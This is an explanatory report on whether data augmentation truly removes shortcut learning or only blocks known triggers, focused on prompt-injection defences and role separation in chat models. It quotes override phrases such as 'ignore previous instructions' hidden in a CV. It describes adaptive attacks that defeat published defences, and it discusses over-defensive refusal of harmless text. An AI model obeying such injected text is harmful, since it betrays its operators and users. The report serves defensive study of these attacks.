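# Does data augmentation remove learned shortcuts or only block the triggers seen in training?

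## Shortcuts, data augmentation and prompt injection

Data augmentation means adding altered or newly created examples, with correct labels, to a machine-learning model's training data. When a model relies on a misleading cue, developers often add examples in which that cue points to the wrong answer, then retrain the model. It is not obvious whether this removes the model's reliance on the cue or only corrects the cases the developers thought of. Researchers have studied the question in image and text classifiers and, more recently, in the security of chat models.

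*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment tool that gives a language model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV's text. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may obey it. Suppose the developer then trains the model on many documents that contain the words "ignore previous instructions", each paired with a response that continues the scoring, and the model stops obeying the phrase. It may have learned to assess the text inside a document without following any instructions there, or it may equally have learned to ignore only that phrase.

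The examples that the developer added don't favour either rule, because both rules give the right response on all of them. The rules give different responses when the next candidate words the same order differently, because a model that only distrusts the phrase would obey. David C similarly points out that attackers have endless ways to reword an attack to get past filters that block known bad phrases. The rules also give different responses when the phrase comes from someone entitled to use it, such as a user who wants the model to drop her earlier request.

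In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) raise the same question about models trained to resist prompt injection. Their two hypotheses are that the model learns to distinguish messages by their source, or that it learns set responses to certain patterns, whichever source contains them. They note that the usual training and test sets place hostile instructions only in the untrusted part of the input. A good score on new attacks is therefore compatible with either hypothesis, because the model may just have become better at recognising what attacks look like.

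### What a shortcut is

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut by which tests a decision rule passes and fails. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that a model has learned. Some rules do not fit even the training examples. Others overfit, meaning that they fit the training examples but fail on new examples of the same kind. Researchers usually check for overfitting by randomly splitting one dataset into a training set and a test set, so that both follow the same distribution. This is called an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test. A shortcut does well on the training data and the i.i.d. test but fails on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data, which differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution does well on all three. The intended cue is the property that the designers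 meant the model to use.

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy image example in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A model could solve this task using at least three rules: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. The i.i.d. test pictures follow the same layout, so a high score on them cannot show which rule the network has learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, the accuracy of a small standard network fell to chance, because it had learned location. They note that the network could not have inferred from its training data that it was meant to use shape.

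*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined natural language inference, a text task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by understanding who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. This word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis stays the same. In MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so a model that followed it would be right on about 89 per cent of the examples to which it applies.

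McCoy and colleagues then built a separate test set, HANS, in which rules such as the overlap rule give the wrong answer for half of the sentence pairs. Four models that had scored well on the ordinary MNLI test got fewer than 10 per cent of those pairs right in most cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent. These results are consistent with the models using the overlap rule but do not prove that they do, and McCoy and colleagues word their conclusion accordingly.

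### How a chat model receives text from several sources

A chat model reads a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Everything the model should take into account has to be in that one sequence, whoever wrote it. In a typical application, the system prompt comes first and holds the developer's standing instructions, such as what the application is for and which tools the model may call. The user's message comes next. If the model calls a tool, for example to open a web page or search a mailbox, the application adds the tool's output to the same sequence. Developers call the application an agent when the model uses tools over several steps to complete a task.

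Delimiter tokens divide the sequence by role, or source. The application passes a list of messages, each with a role and content, to a software library, which joins them according to a fixed pattern called the chat template. Wang and colleagues describe the template of Meta's Llama 3 models, which begins with a special token marking the start of the text. Two header tokens then enclose the word "system", the system prompt follows, and an end-of-turn token closes it. The user's part has the same form. The sequence ends with a header for the assistant, after which the model begins to write. The content tokens carry no role label. A word in the user's message is the same token as that word in the system prompt, and only its position and the surrounding delimiters indicate which part it belongs to.

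This arrangement is weaker than the one that protects databases. David C compares it with parameterised queries in SQL, the common database language, which keep a visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine can never run that text as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent mechanism and has to learn to act on the boundary that the delimiters mark. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method for defending agents, assumes a library written well enough that outside text can never become a genuine delimiter. An attacker can still write text that imitates one, and whether the model treats the imitation as genuine again depends on what it has learned.

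Role separation is the ability to treat text according to its labelled source, whatever the text says. In one of Wang and colleagues' training examples, the system prompt asks the model to classify a question by whether it calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer. The user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" A model that separates roles replies "Hypothetical", while a model that does not may start to discuss immortality. The user's text is an innocent question that a chat model would normally answer, and no attacker is involved.

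The two groups trust different parts of the input, which matters when comparing their results. Wang and colleagues study a two-role setting in which the system prompt holds the instructions and the user's text counts only as data. Chen and colleagues trust both the system prompt and the user, and put outside material such as web pages into an additional role for untrusted input. Ignoring the user's instructions is therefore correct behaviour in Wang and colleagues' study but a malfunction in Chen and colleagues'.

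### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it follow an instruction that its operator or user did not give. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes the weakness to combining untrusted text with a prompt written by a more trusted party. It classifies the attacks by who carries them out. In a direct injection, the attacker is the application's user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who cannot access the conversation but controls something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The hidden line in the CV is an indirect injection that targets the recruiter.

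In a jailbreak, a related attack, the user tries to get around the restrictions on what a model may produce, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. Chen and colleagues assume a well-meaning user, so they leave jailbreaks and direct injections out of their study. Following instructions only from trusted sources would do little to prevent a jailbreak, because the harmful request comes from a user whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

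A trigger is a specific pattern that sets off an unwanted behaviour. In the CV example, the trigger is the phrase about previous instructions. Security researchers also use the word more narrowly, for a pattern that activates a planted backdoor. For example, an adversary who can tamper with an image classifier or its training data may teach it to give a chosen label whenever a small square of white pixels appears in the picture. The weakness in the recruitment tool arose without anyone planting it, from the instruction-following training that makes the model useful. This report calls a pattern that activates a deliberate backdoor a "planted backdoor trigger".

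### Fine-tuning, augmentation and adversarial training

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives it general knowledge of language. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, more specific set of examples to adapt it to a task or a way of behaving. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable after the prompt. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models this way on roughly 2,300 examples built from 50 system instructions. Chen and colleagues use a variant called preference optimisation, in which each prompt comes with one desirable and one undesirable response. Training widens the gap in probability between the two, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

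Augmentation changes which examples go into this process. It can serve different purposes, and each requires the developer to know different things beforehand.

*Varying an irrelevant cue.* If stars and moons appeared in every corner equally often, location would no longer predict the answer, so a model would gain nothing by relying on it. The developer has to suspect that location might matter, but doesn't need to know whether the model uses it. Robotics engineers similarly vary the colours, textures and lighting of a simulation so that a robot trained in it does not depend on the simulation's particular appearance. Chen and colleagues vary the position of injected instructions. They place 45 per cent of their training injections at the start of the untrusted text and 45 per cent at the end; the remaining 10 per cent are of a type that has to come last.

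*Adding counterexamples to a known shortcut.* The developer has identified a particular rule that the model uses and adds cases in which it gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues added sentence pairs like those in HANS to the MNLI training data. They had counted 2,158 examples in that data that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so about 1,900 more counterexamples would make the rule right only half of the time. Wang and colleagues suspected that their model recognised instructions by the type of task, treating a request to classify or to check grammar as an instruction wherever it appeared. Their counterexamples swap the contents of the system and user parts. In a swapped version of the example above, the system prompt would contain the question about living forever, the user would send the request to classify, and the correct response would be to answer the question.

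*Adding known attacks.* The developer collects or simulates attacks and pairs each with the response the model should have given. Chen and colleagues build theirs from ordinary instruction data. In one example, the instruction asks for a recipe, and the untrusted input contains the name of a dish, "Omelette", followed by an unrelated question about the origins of yoga. The desirable response is a recipe for an omelette, and the undesirable one is about yoga. This approach is convenient because it requires no theory of why the attack works. However, it is unclear what the model will learn from the examples, because the injected text differs from the legitimate instruction in several ways. It comes from another source, appears in a particular position and is off topic, and the model could use any of these as its cue for what to ignore. Such training may remove the shortcut, block only the attacks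 shown, replace the shortcut with another or make the model over-cautious with harmless text.

A single training set can combine these purposes, as that of Chen and colleagues does when it varies the position of known attacks.

Adversarial training augments the training data with attacks tailored to the current model. The procedure searches for an altered input that makes the model fail, adds it with the correct label, updates the model and then searches for failures in the updated version. A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can learn to handle every example, after which more training on them helps little, whereas in adversarial training the examples change as the model does. The repeated searches take a lot of computation, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the gain in robustness usually comes with some loss of accuracy on unaltered data. The search also covers only the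 kinds of alteration that the developer allows.

### Attack success rate and utility

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so a lower figure is safer. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's response or action fulfils the attacker's objective, even if the model also completes the user's task. The rate depends heavily on which goal is counted. On WASP, a test of agents that navigate web pages, they report that attacks on undefended Llama 3.3 70B reach an intermediate stage 20.2 per cent of the time and their final goal 2.4 per cent of the time. An ASR covers only the attacks tested, so a figure of zero means that none of those attacks worked. Wang and colleagues instead report the share of attacked prompts that the model handles correctly, so a higher figure is safer.

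Utility is how well the defended model still does its ordinary work. Wang and colleagues measure it partly by testing whether the model, acting as a password checker, correctly grants or denies access when inputs contain no attack. Chen and colleagues use eight benchmarks, ranging from general knowledge to agent tasks that require tool calls. An ASR means little without a utility measure, since a model that returned an empty answer to every prompt would resist all injections.

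## How to tell a removed shortcut from a blocked trigger

A developer who has retrained a model on known attacks may find that the attack success rate (ASR) is near zero and utility has barely fallen. Four different outcomes are consistent with those results. In each, the shortcut is the undefended model's tendency to follow any text that reads like an instruction, and the intended cue is the role the text belongs to.

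### Four outcomes with the same score

*Removal* means that changing the cue no longer changes the model's decision, even when the cue takes a form that was not in the training data. For example, a line in a CV would affect the decision no more when phrased as an order than when phrased as a plain statement. *Blocking* means that the model resists the attacks it saw in training and close variants, but other attacks that exploit the same weakness still work. *Replacement* means that the model has stopped relying on one shortcut and now relies on another. *Over-defence* means that the model refuses or ignores harmless input because it resembles an attack.

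Suppose a benchmark for the CV-scoring tool contains several hundred CVs with the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and a demand for approval, and the recruiter's instruction always comes before the CV. Four models with different training could all reach an ASR of zero. A model whose shortcut was removed assesses the whole CV and follows no instructions in it. A model whose trigger was only blocked disregards sentences with that phrase but obeys the same demand when it is worded differently. A model with a replacement shortcut might follow whichever instruction comes first, so it would obey the CV if the CV came before the recruiter's instruction. An over-defensive model might decline to score any CV with command-like wording, including that of a safety officer who "trained staff never to ignore an alarm".

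| Outcome | Benchmark attack | Same demand, reworded | Benchmark attack, CV placed first | Harmless CV containing "ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Resists | Resists | Resists | Scores it |
| Blocking | Resists | Obeys | Resists | Scores it |
| Replacement | Resists | Resists | Obeys | Scores it |
| Over-defence | Resists | Resists | Resists | Refuses |

Real models can show several of these outcomes at once. A model that treats one phrase as a sign of an attack may still follow reworded attacks and also refuse harmless CVs that contain the phrase. An ordinary utility test would reveal the refusals only if enough of its documents contained such wording.

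### New attacks and harmless lookalikes

One check is to keep whole types of attack out of the training data and then test the model on them. An i.i.d. test is weaker because examples from one collection share much of their wording and format. For classifiers of malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that standard cross-validation, which holds back part of the pooled data, overestimated generalisation by 8 to 16 percentage points.

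If the model resists the types of attack seen in training but fails on a new type, augmentation most likely only blocked the familiar triggers. If it also resists the new type, it has not just memorised the training attacks, but it may still have the shortcut and have learned more broadly what attacks look like.

Harmless text that looks like an attack can expose a shortcut. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set of benign prompts containing words common in injections, such as "ignore". It is meant for guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts before the main model processes them. Because every prompt is benign, every alarm is false. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-alarm rate of a guard model called Granite rose from 1.77 per cent on prompts with one such word to 10.62 per cent on prompts with three, which suggests that the words themselves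 affect its decisions. Another guard, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms. A guard that never raised an alarm would get the same result, so the test also needs a measure of how many attacks LLaDA-Guard catches.

Paired inputs can show more precisely which cue is responsible. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare a harmless prompt with two altered versions. One adds a word that is common in attacks, such as "override", and the other adds a technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If refusals increase with the attack word but not with the technical term, the cause is that word and not just the addition of a word. They test position by joining two harmless questions in one prompt and comparing how often the model refuses each. They also ask each question by itself to check whether the model refuses it regardless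 of position.

Because only one thing changes within a pair, this design gives clear evidence that a particular cue affects the decision. But it covers only the cues the testers thought to vary. A model could pass the word pairs and the position pairs and still depend on something else, such as the topic or language of the text.

### Moving the same text to another role

None of these checks varies the intended cue. To do that, testers have to keep the text the same and change its role. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turn this into a formal measure. Their separation score for a model g is

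sep(g) = E [ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where s is the task, d is the data and x is a short extra request. The first argument of g is the part of the input reserved for instructions, and the second is the part reserved for data. D measures how much two distributions of responses differ, and E averages over many examples. A model that simply joined the two parts together would respond identically wherever x stood, so its score would be zero. A model that follows instructions only in their proper place would respond very differently in the two cases and score high.

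Nobody can list every possible response, so Zverev and colleagues look for a telltale word. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the extra request is for the name for a group of crows. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model answers the request, and almost certainly not if it only analyses the sentiment. The practical score is the share of requests left unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those that the model answers when they are in the instructions. None of the requests is hostile, so a model cannot score well merely by recognising attacks.

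A model can score well on separation by ignoring requests in general. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models to separate instructions from data, and the average separation score rose from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent. But the models' utility, measured as the share of requests in the instruction part that they answered, fell from 67.8 to 50.0 per cent. Llama-2 reached 93.3 per cent separation with a utility of only 16.5 per cent, so it ignored about five in six requests that it should have answered. A model that answered a random sixth of requests, whether they were in the instruction part or the data, would have a separation score above 80 per cent, so the score has to be read together with utility.

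Changing a text's role usually also changes its position and any source label. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these features separately while keeping the wording of each instruction fixed. It tested 14 open-weight models in 26 configurations, with most models run both with and without a reasoning mode. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either one. That share was 23 to 63 per cent when the instructions were in separate messages.

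In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, an operator's policy at the start of the input took precedence less often when it was in the system message (the developer message in one family of models) than when it was labelled text in a user message. This held in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. A model that behaves differently after system and user text are swapped may therefore be responding to order or to message boundaries. If so, training has replaced one shortcut with another, and testers would need to vary position and role independently to find the new one.

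### Hypotheses A and B

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model resists injections. Under Hypothesis A, it distinguishes roles, and under Hypothesis B, it matches patterns regardless of which role contains them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, draw the same distinction between "role perception" and "attack memorization". Hypothesis A corresponds to removing the shortcut. Hypothesis B could correspond to blocking triggers if the patterns are narrow, or to over-defence if they are broad enough to include harmless text.

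Standard tests cannot show whether a model resists an instruction because the user sent it or because it looks hostile, since they contain no hostile-looking instructions in the system prompt. Adding more attacks, or more inventive ones, to the user's part does not help, because the model would resist them under either rule.

In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote system prompts for ten domains, including finance, law and healthcare. Each prompt specified a kind of request to refuse and the exact wording of the refusal. For example, a financial assistant was to offer general tips but not specific investment advice, and the user asked whether to put $10,000 into Tesla or cryptocurrency. They also added an override sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints and give the user what they asked for. They put it at the start of the user's message in one version and at the end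 of the system prompt in the other.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with a copy fine-tuned on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, Wallace and colleagues' training scheme for ranking system messages above user messages. The base model refused 100 per cent of the time when the override was in the user's message and 74 per cent when it was in the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 and 99.2 per cent of the time, so the override's position affected it much less. They suggest that such fine-tuning may promote consistent pattern matching instead of role separation, as Hypothesis B would predict.

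A considerable strength of the design is that both versions keep the words in the same order, with the override between the system's constraints and the user's request, and only the delimiters move. The result is also unlikely to be due to chance. The test used 50 prompts with ten sampled responses each. Even if all ten responses to each prompt agreed, so that there were only 50 independent observations, the margin of error on the 74 per cent would be about 12 points, and the fine-tuned model's rate was 25 points higher.

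Inferring pattern matching from equal refusal rates is less secure, mainly because the second version of the system prompt contradicts itself. It contains an instruction to refuse, followed by one to ignore that constraint. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines an instruction as active unless a conflicting instruction of higher privilege overrides it. These two instructions have equal privilege because both are in the system prompt, so both stay active, and no response can satisfy them. A model with perfect role separation could reasonably follow the override because it comes last, or keep refusing because that is more cautious. The fine-tuning may have changed how the model settles such conflicts without affecting its ability to tell roles apart. Ye and colleagues similarly note that when an experiment moves instructions between roles, unchanged output could mean that the model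 misperceives the role, or that it perceives the role correctly but disregards the hierarchy.

Results from other models make this alternative more plausible. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in one system message, the models followed the second in only 11 to 36 per cent of the replies that followed either. The base GPT-3.5 failed to refuse 26 per cent of the time when the override came second, which is within that range. Models thus commonly settle a contradiction inside the system prompt by keeping to the earlier instruction, and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 may have done so more consistently.

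The experiment also included only requests that the system prompt said to refuse, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent in both versions. Over-defence would therefore have produced the same results as the pattern matching that Wang and colleagues inferred. They tested only one model and one override sentence, and they had to reconstruct the training data from Wallace and colleagues' scheme. The result may not hold for models that developers have trained on the original data.

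The experiment shows that a model can refuse almost perfectly while hardly responding to role. A better test of whether the model matches patterns would take a harmless instruction whose treatment depends only on role, such as a request to answer in French, and move it between the system and user parts. It would also include users who should get an answer. Wang and colleagues' main experiments come closer to this because they swap the entire contents of the two parts.

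### Adaptive attacks

Static attacks are fixed in advance, so a developer can train on them or on something similar. An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that defeat the defended model and uses the results of each attempt to guide the next. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in this way. Most of the defences had an attack success rate near zero in their original evaluations, but under adaptive attack the rate was above 90 per cent for most of the 12.

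A successful adaptive attack shows that a defence has a gap, but not always that the original shortcut survives, because the attack may exploit a different weakness. Testers can investigate this by comparing which kinds of attack work with and without the defence. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in the types of attack that succeeded for three defences that change the prompt but not the model's parameters. This suggests that the defences left the underlying weakness in place.

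How much a failed search shows depends on who or what is searching. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A developer who had run only the automated search would have considered almost a third of those cases secure. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in an empirical evaluation never proves it robust. Adaptive attacks also do not measure over-defence.

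Blocking triggers can still help. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every detector they tried.

### Probes of internal representations

Behavioural tests show only what a model does on the inputs tested. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from those activations, such as whether the prompt contains an injection. For example, Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict role, using identical text placed inside different role delimiters.

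Probes can themselves learn shortcuts. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious banners in the screenshots that a web-browsing model receives. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random attacked input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then replaced the malicious text with gibberish of the same length, in the same place, font and colour, and could not show that the probe scored the malicious banners higher than the gibberish. The probe may have detected little more than the presence of a banner. But this comparison had only 20 test cases, so they also warn against concluding that the probe ignored content altogether.

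An accurate probe may still measure the wrong property. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, on both successful attacks, which the model followed, and unsuccessful ones. On a Qwen model, a probe trained to recognise the presence of an injection had an AUC of 0.898 for unsuccessful attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. A method that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction had an AUC of 0.691 for unsuccessful attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. The presence of an injection and its influence on the response evidently leave different traces in the model's internal state.

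Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 agent turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47 per cent of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took a non-defensive action. Finding role information inside a model with a probe therefore does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter that information directly, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the model's decision changed.

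### When every attack fails

A model can resist new types of attack, paired variations and a long adaptive search and still have a shortcut that is blocked rather than removed, because some untried input might bring back the old behaviour. If no such input exists, the shortcut counts as removed by definition, whatever the model computes internally, even if it relies on a vast store of learned patterns that covers every possible case.

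Those patterns could not be in the wording alone, though, because the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction in a system prompt and an injection in a web page. A model that relies only on wording will either follow the injection or ignore the operator's instruction. Testers can therefore detect such a model, even if no attack has succeeded against it, by moving its supposed triggers into a trusted role and checking whether it follows them, as it should. The triggers must not contradict anything else in that role, or the test will have the same flaw as the one on GPT-3.5.

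If a model handles both placements correctly across a wide range of harmless and hostile sentences, it must be using something that differs between the roles. If its decisions still follow role when testers vary position, labels and message boundaries separately, there are few explanations other than that the shortcut was removed. This evidence would still cover only the kinds of variation tested.

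Evidence about the model's internal mechanism could support a wider claim. If altering an internal signal for role changed which text the model obeyed, that would show that its decisions depended on the signal. Researchers would also need to show that an attacker could not alter the signal in the same way through wording. Ye and colleagues report that in the models they examined, text written in the style of a trusted role is represented internally as that role, even when its delimiters mark it as another.

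## Why removing one shortcut can leave the model relying on another

Augmentation only changes how well each cue predicts the right answer during training, so developers cannot use it to choose which cue the model relies on. If the altered examples make one shortcut useless, the model may turn to the intended cue or to another shortcut that the alterations left intact.

### The augmented objective

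Ordinary training searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss over N training examples as small as possible. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output for an input x is from the correct label y. With augmentation, the developer also chooses a set of transformations, such as recolouring an image or moving an instruction, and training averages over those as well:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ E_t [ ℓ(θ; t(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

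Here t is a randomly drawn transformation, which may leave the example unchanged, and E_t is the average over the draws. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, write the same objective as the ordinary average loss over an augmented dataset. The label yᵢ stays the same, so the transformation must not change the right answer. If it does, as when Wang and colleagues swap the system and user text, the developer has to supply a new label.

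With unlimited data, a flexible enough model that minimises log loss learns the true probability of each label given all the cues in the augmented data. Let s be a shortcut, c all the other cues, and y the label. The best predictor ignores s if P(y | c, s) = P(y | c), meaning that s adds no information about the label once the other cues are known. The developer can guarantee this by making s independent of y and c jointly, for example by redrawing s at random for every example, regardless of its label or other cues.

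A model can rely on a cue that is independent of the label if the cue helps it interpret another one. Suppose a model has to tell photographs taken by day from photographs taken at night, and a printer has turned half of each kind into negatives and given the negatives a black border. The border is equally common on day and night pictures, so it doesn't predict the label by itself. Neither does brightness, because a dark picture may be a night scene or the negative of a day scene. But the border shows which pictures are negatives, so the model can classify every picture correctly by using the border and brightness together. A developer who had checked only that the border does not correlate with the label would wrongly expect the model to ignore it.

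### An example with three cues

Suppose two labels are equally common and three cues are independent given the label. The intended cue agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time, shortcut 1 agrees 99 per cent and shortcut 2 agrees 90 per cent. The best predictor gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the cue agrees with the label. It then adds up the weights of the cues that favour each label and chooses the label with the larger total.

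The weights are 1.73 for the intended cue, 4.60 for shortcut 1 and 2.20 for shortcut 2. The intended cue and shortcut 2 together weigh only 3.93, so the predictor follows shortcut 1 even when both other cues indicate the opposite answer. Its accuracy is 99 per cent on ordinary data. If testers set shortcut 1 by coin toss, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which is chance.

Now suppose the developer randomises shortcut 1 throughout the training data. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that, for models of this kind, the randomised cue's weight becomes exactly zero and the other weights don't change. Shortcut 2 then outweighs the intended cue by 2.20 to 1.73, so the new predictor follows shortcut 2. The predictor follows the intended cue only if the developer randomises both shortcuts.

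| Training data | Ordinary test | Shortcut 1 randomised | Shortcut 2 randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Shortcut 1 randomised | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Both randomised | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The developer would probably test the first repair by randomising shortcut 1, and on that test the repair raises accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent. On a test that randomises shortcut 2, the same repair lowers accuracy from 99 to 50 per cent. Each repair also lowers accuracy on ordinary data, because the shortcuts predict the label there. A developer who compared the three models on an ordinary test would therefore choose the one that relies on shortcut 1.

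Developers often keep the original examples and add altered ones. If shortcut 1 is randomised in half of the training examples, it agrees with the label 74.5 per cent of the time overall and its weight is 1.07. No cue then outweighs the other two combined, so the best predictor chooses the label that at least two cues support. It is right 98.3 per cent of the time on ordinary data, 87.5 per cent with shortcut 1 randomised, 92 per cent with shortcut 2 randomised and 67.5 per cent with both randomised. With this mixture, the predictor does not switch completely to shortcut 2, but it still depends partly on both shortcuts.

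### The find-and-fix argument

In their experiments on role separation, Wang and colleagues found one shortcut, repaired it by augmentation and then found another. They call this a "find-and-fix" approach and argue that it leads to an endless cycle, since "new shortcuts will likely emerge in any training setup". They give the argument in a few sentences. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Augmentation constrains a model only with respect to the cues it varies.
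2. Other cues that predict the label remain.
3. Among the remaining cues, training favours the easiest to learn.
4. The intended cue is seldom the easiest.

It follows that each repair moves the model on to another shortcut.

In the three-cue example, the predictor relies on the shortcuts because they are more reliable than the intended cue, regardless of how easy they are to learn. In role separation, however, the intended cue is perfectly reliable, because a text's role always determines whether the model should follow it. The argument therefore depends much more on the claims about how easy cues are to learn than the example suggests.

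### Varying many cues at once

The training objective does not penalize a model for relying on a cue that augmentation leaves unchanged. But a single transformation can vary many cues, including some that the developer never identified. For example, pasting an animal onto a new background changes the trees, the light and the weather together. Similarly, swapping the system and user text breaks the link between role and every property of the wording, but the system part still comes first, so the model can still rely on position.

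Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state when such a transformation works. Their example is a set of photographs of cows and camels, in which the country where the photographer worked affects both the animal and the landscape. A model may therefore use the landscape to identify the animal. The direct remedy would be an intervention, such as moving a cow into a desert and photographing it there. Augmentation can simulate this if altering the finished photograph has the same result as altering the landscape before taking it:

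aug( f(h_d, h_y) ) = f( do(h_d), h_y )

In this equation, f is the process that produces the image, h_d represents the features that depend on the setting, and h_y represents the features that depend on the label. The expression do(h_d) means setting h_d from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The transformation has to change all of h_d and leave h_y untouched. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot check this and may be changing only part of h_d.

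One experiment used artificial data with five misleading features and five intended ones to test what happens when augmentation covers only some of the misleading features. Adding noise to misleading features reduced the model's error in new settings, but all five needed noise before the error matched that of a model given only the intended features. Mistakenly adding noise to intended features increased the error, but the model still did better than one trained without augmentation if at least three misleading features also had noise.

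Ilse and colleagues ran an experiment much like the three-cue example, in which a model had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape agreed with the label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training set and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test set. A model trained without augmentation scored 17.1 per cent on the test. Randomly changing hue and position during training raised the score to 74.1 per cent, close to the 75 per cent achievable from shape alone, so augmentation removed the reliance on colour for this pair of cues.

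Applying every available transformation to cover as many cues as possible can reduce accuracy. When Ilse and colleagues applied all ten transformations on their list, accuracy on all three image benchmarks was between 8.7 and 25.4 percentage points lower than with a selected few. They suggest that some combinations destroy the features that identify the object.

Gao and colleagues explain which features of the data a developer should leave unchanged. Among other tasks, they studied identifying animals in pictures from fixed cameras. Some of the background is useful because it shows the habitat. For example, a Guatemalan forest is evidence that the animal is not an elephant. Other details, such as whether there are two trees or three, are unrelated to the species. But with few cameras, such a detail may correlate with a species in the training set by chance. Taking more pictures with the same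 cameras does not remove the correlation, because the same trees appear in the new pictures.

In a linear version of the problem, Gao and colleagues compare three kinds of augmentation by their excess error, the error above that of the best possible model. Suppose there are D training cameras and p background features, with D smaller than p. Without augmentation, the expected excess error is at least K(1 − D/p), where K does not depend on D. Generic changes such as flipping the image do not change this bound. Randomising the whole background gives an excess error of K regardless of the number of cameras, because the model can no longer use the habitat either. If only the misleading details are randomised, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(D)/D once there are enough cameras relative to the number of useful background features.

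Their experiments support this ranking. For the animal pictures, they measured macro F1, a score that is lowered by missed animals and false identifications and weights every species equally. On cameras not used in training, the score was 30.2 without augmentation, 34.7 when they pasted animals onto any background, and 36.5 when they used only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species. The corresponding scores for recognising birds by their calls were 27.8, 33.7 and 37.8. Even pasting onto any background helped, so broad coverage is a substantial objection to the find-and-fix argument. But the more selective method worked better, and it required the developer to know in advance which part of the background was useful.

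### Shortcuts too weak to matter

Some predictive cues will remain after any realistic augmentation, but they need not change the model's decisions. Alavi calls a shortcut covered if the training data randomise it. Alavi shows that the model correctly classifies every input on which the intended cue is right, whichever way the shortcuts point, if and only if the intended cue weighs more than all the uncovered shortcuts combined.

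In the three-cue example, randomising shortcut 1 fails this test because 2.20 is greater than 1.73. If shortcut 2 had agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, its weight would have been 1.39. Randomising shortcut 1 alone would have been enough, and the model would have scored 85 per cent in all four conditions. A small difference in the strength of a shortcut the developer may never have noticed therefore determines whether shortcut 1 is removed or merely replaced by another.

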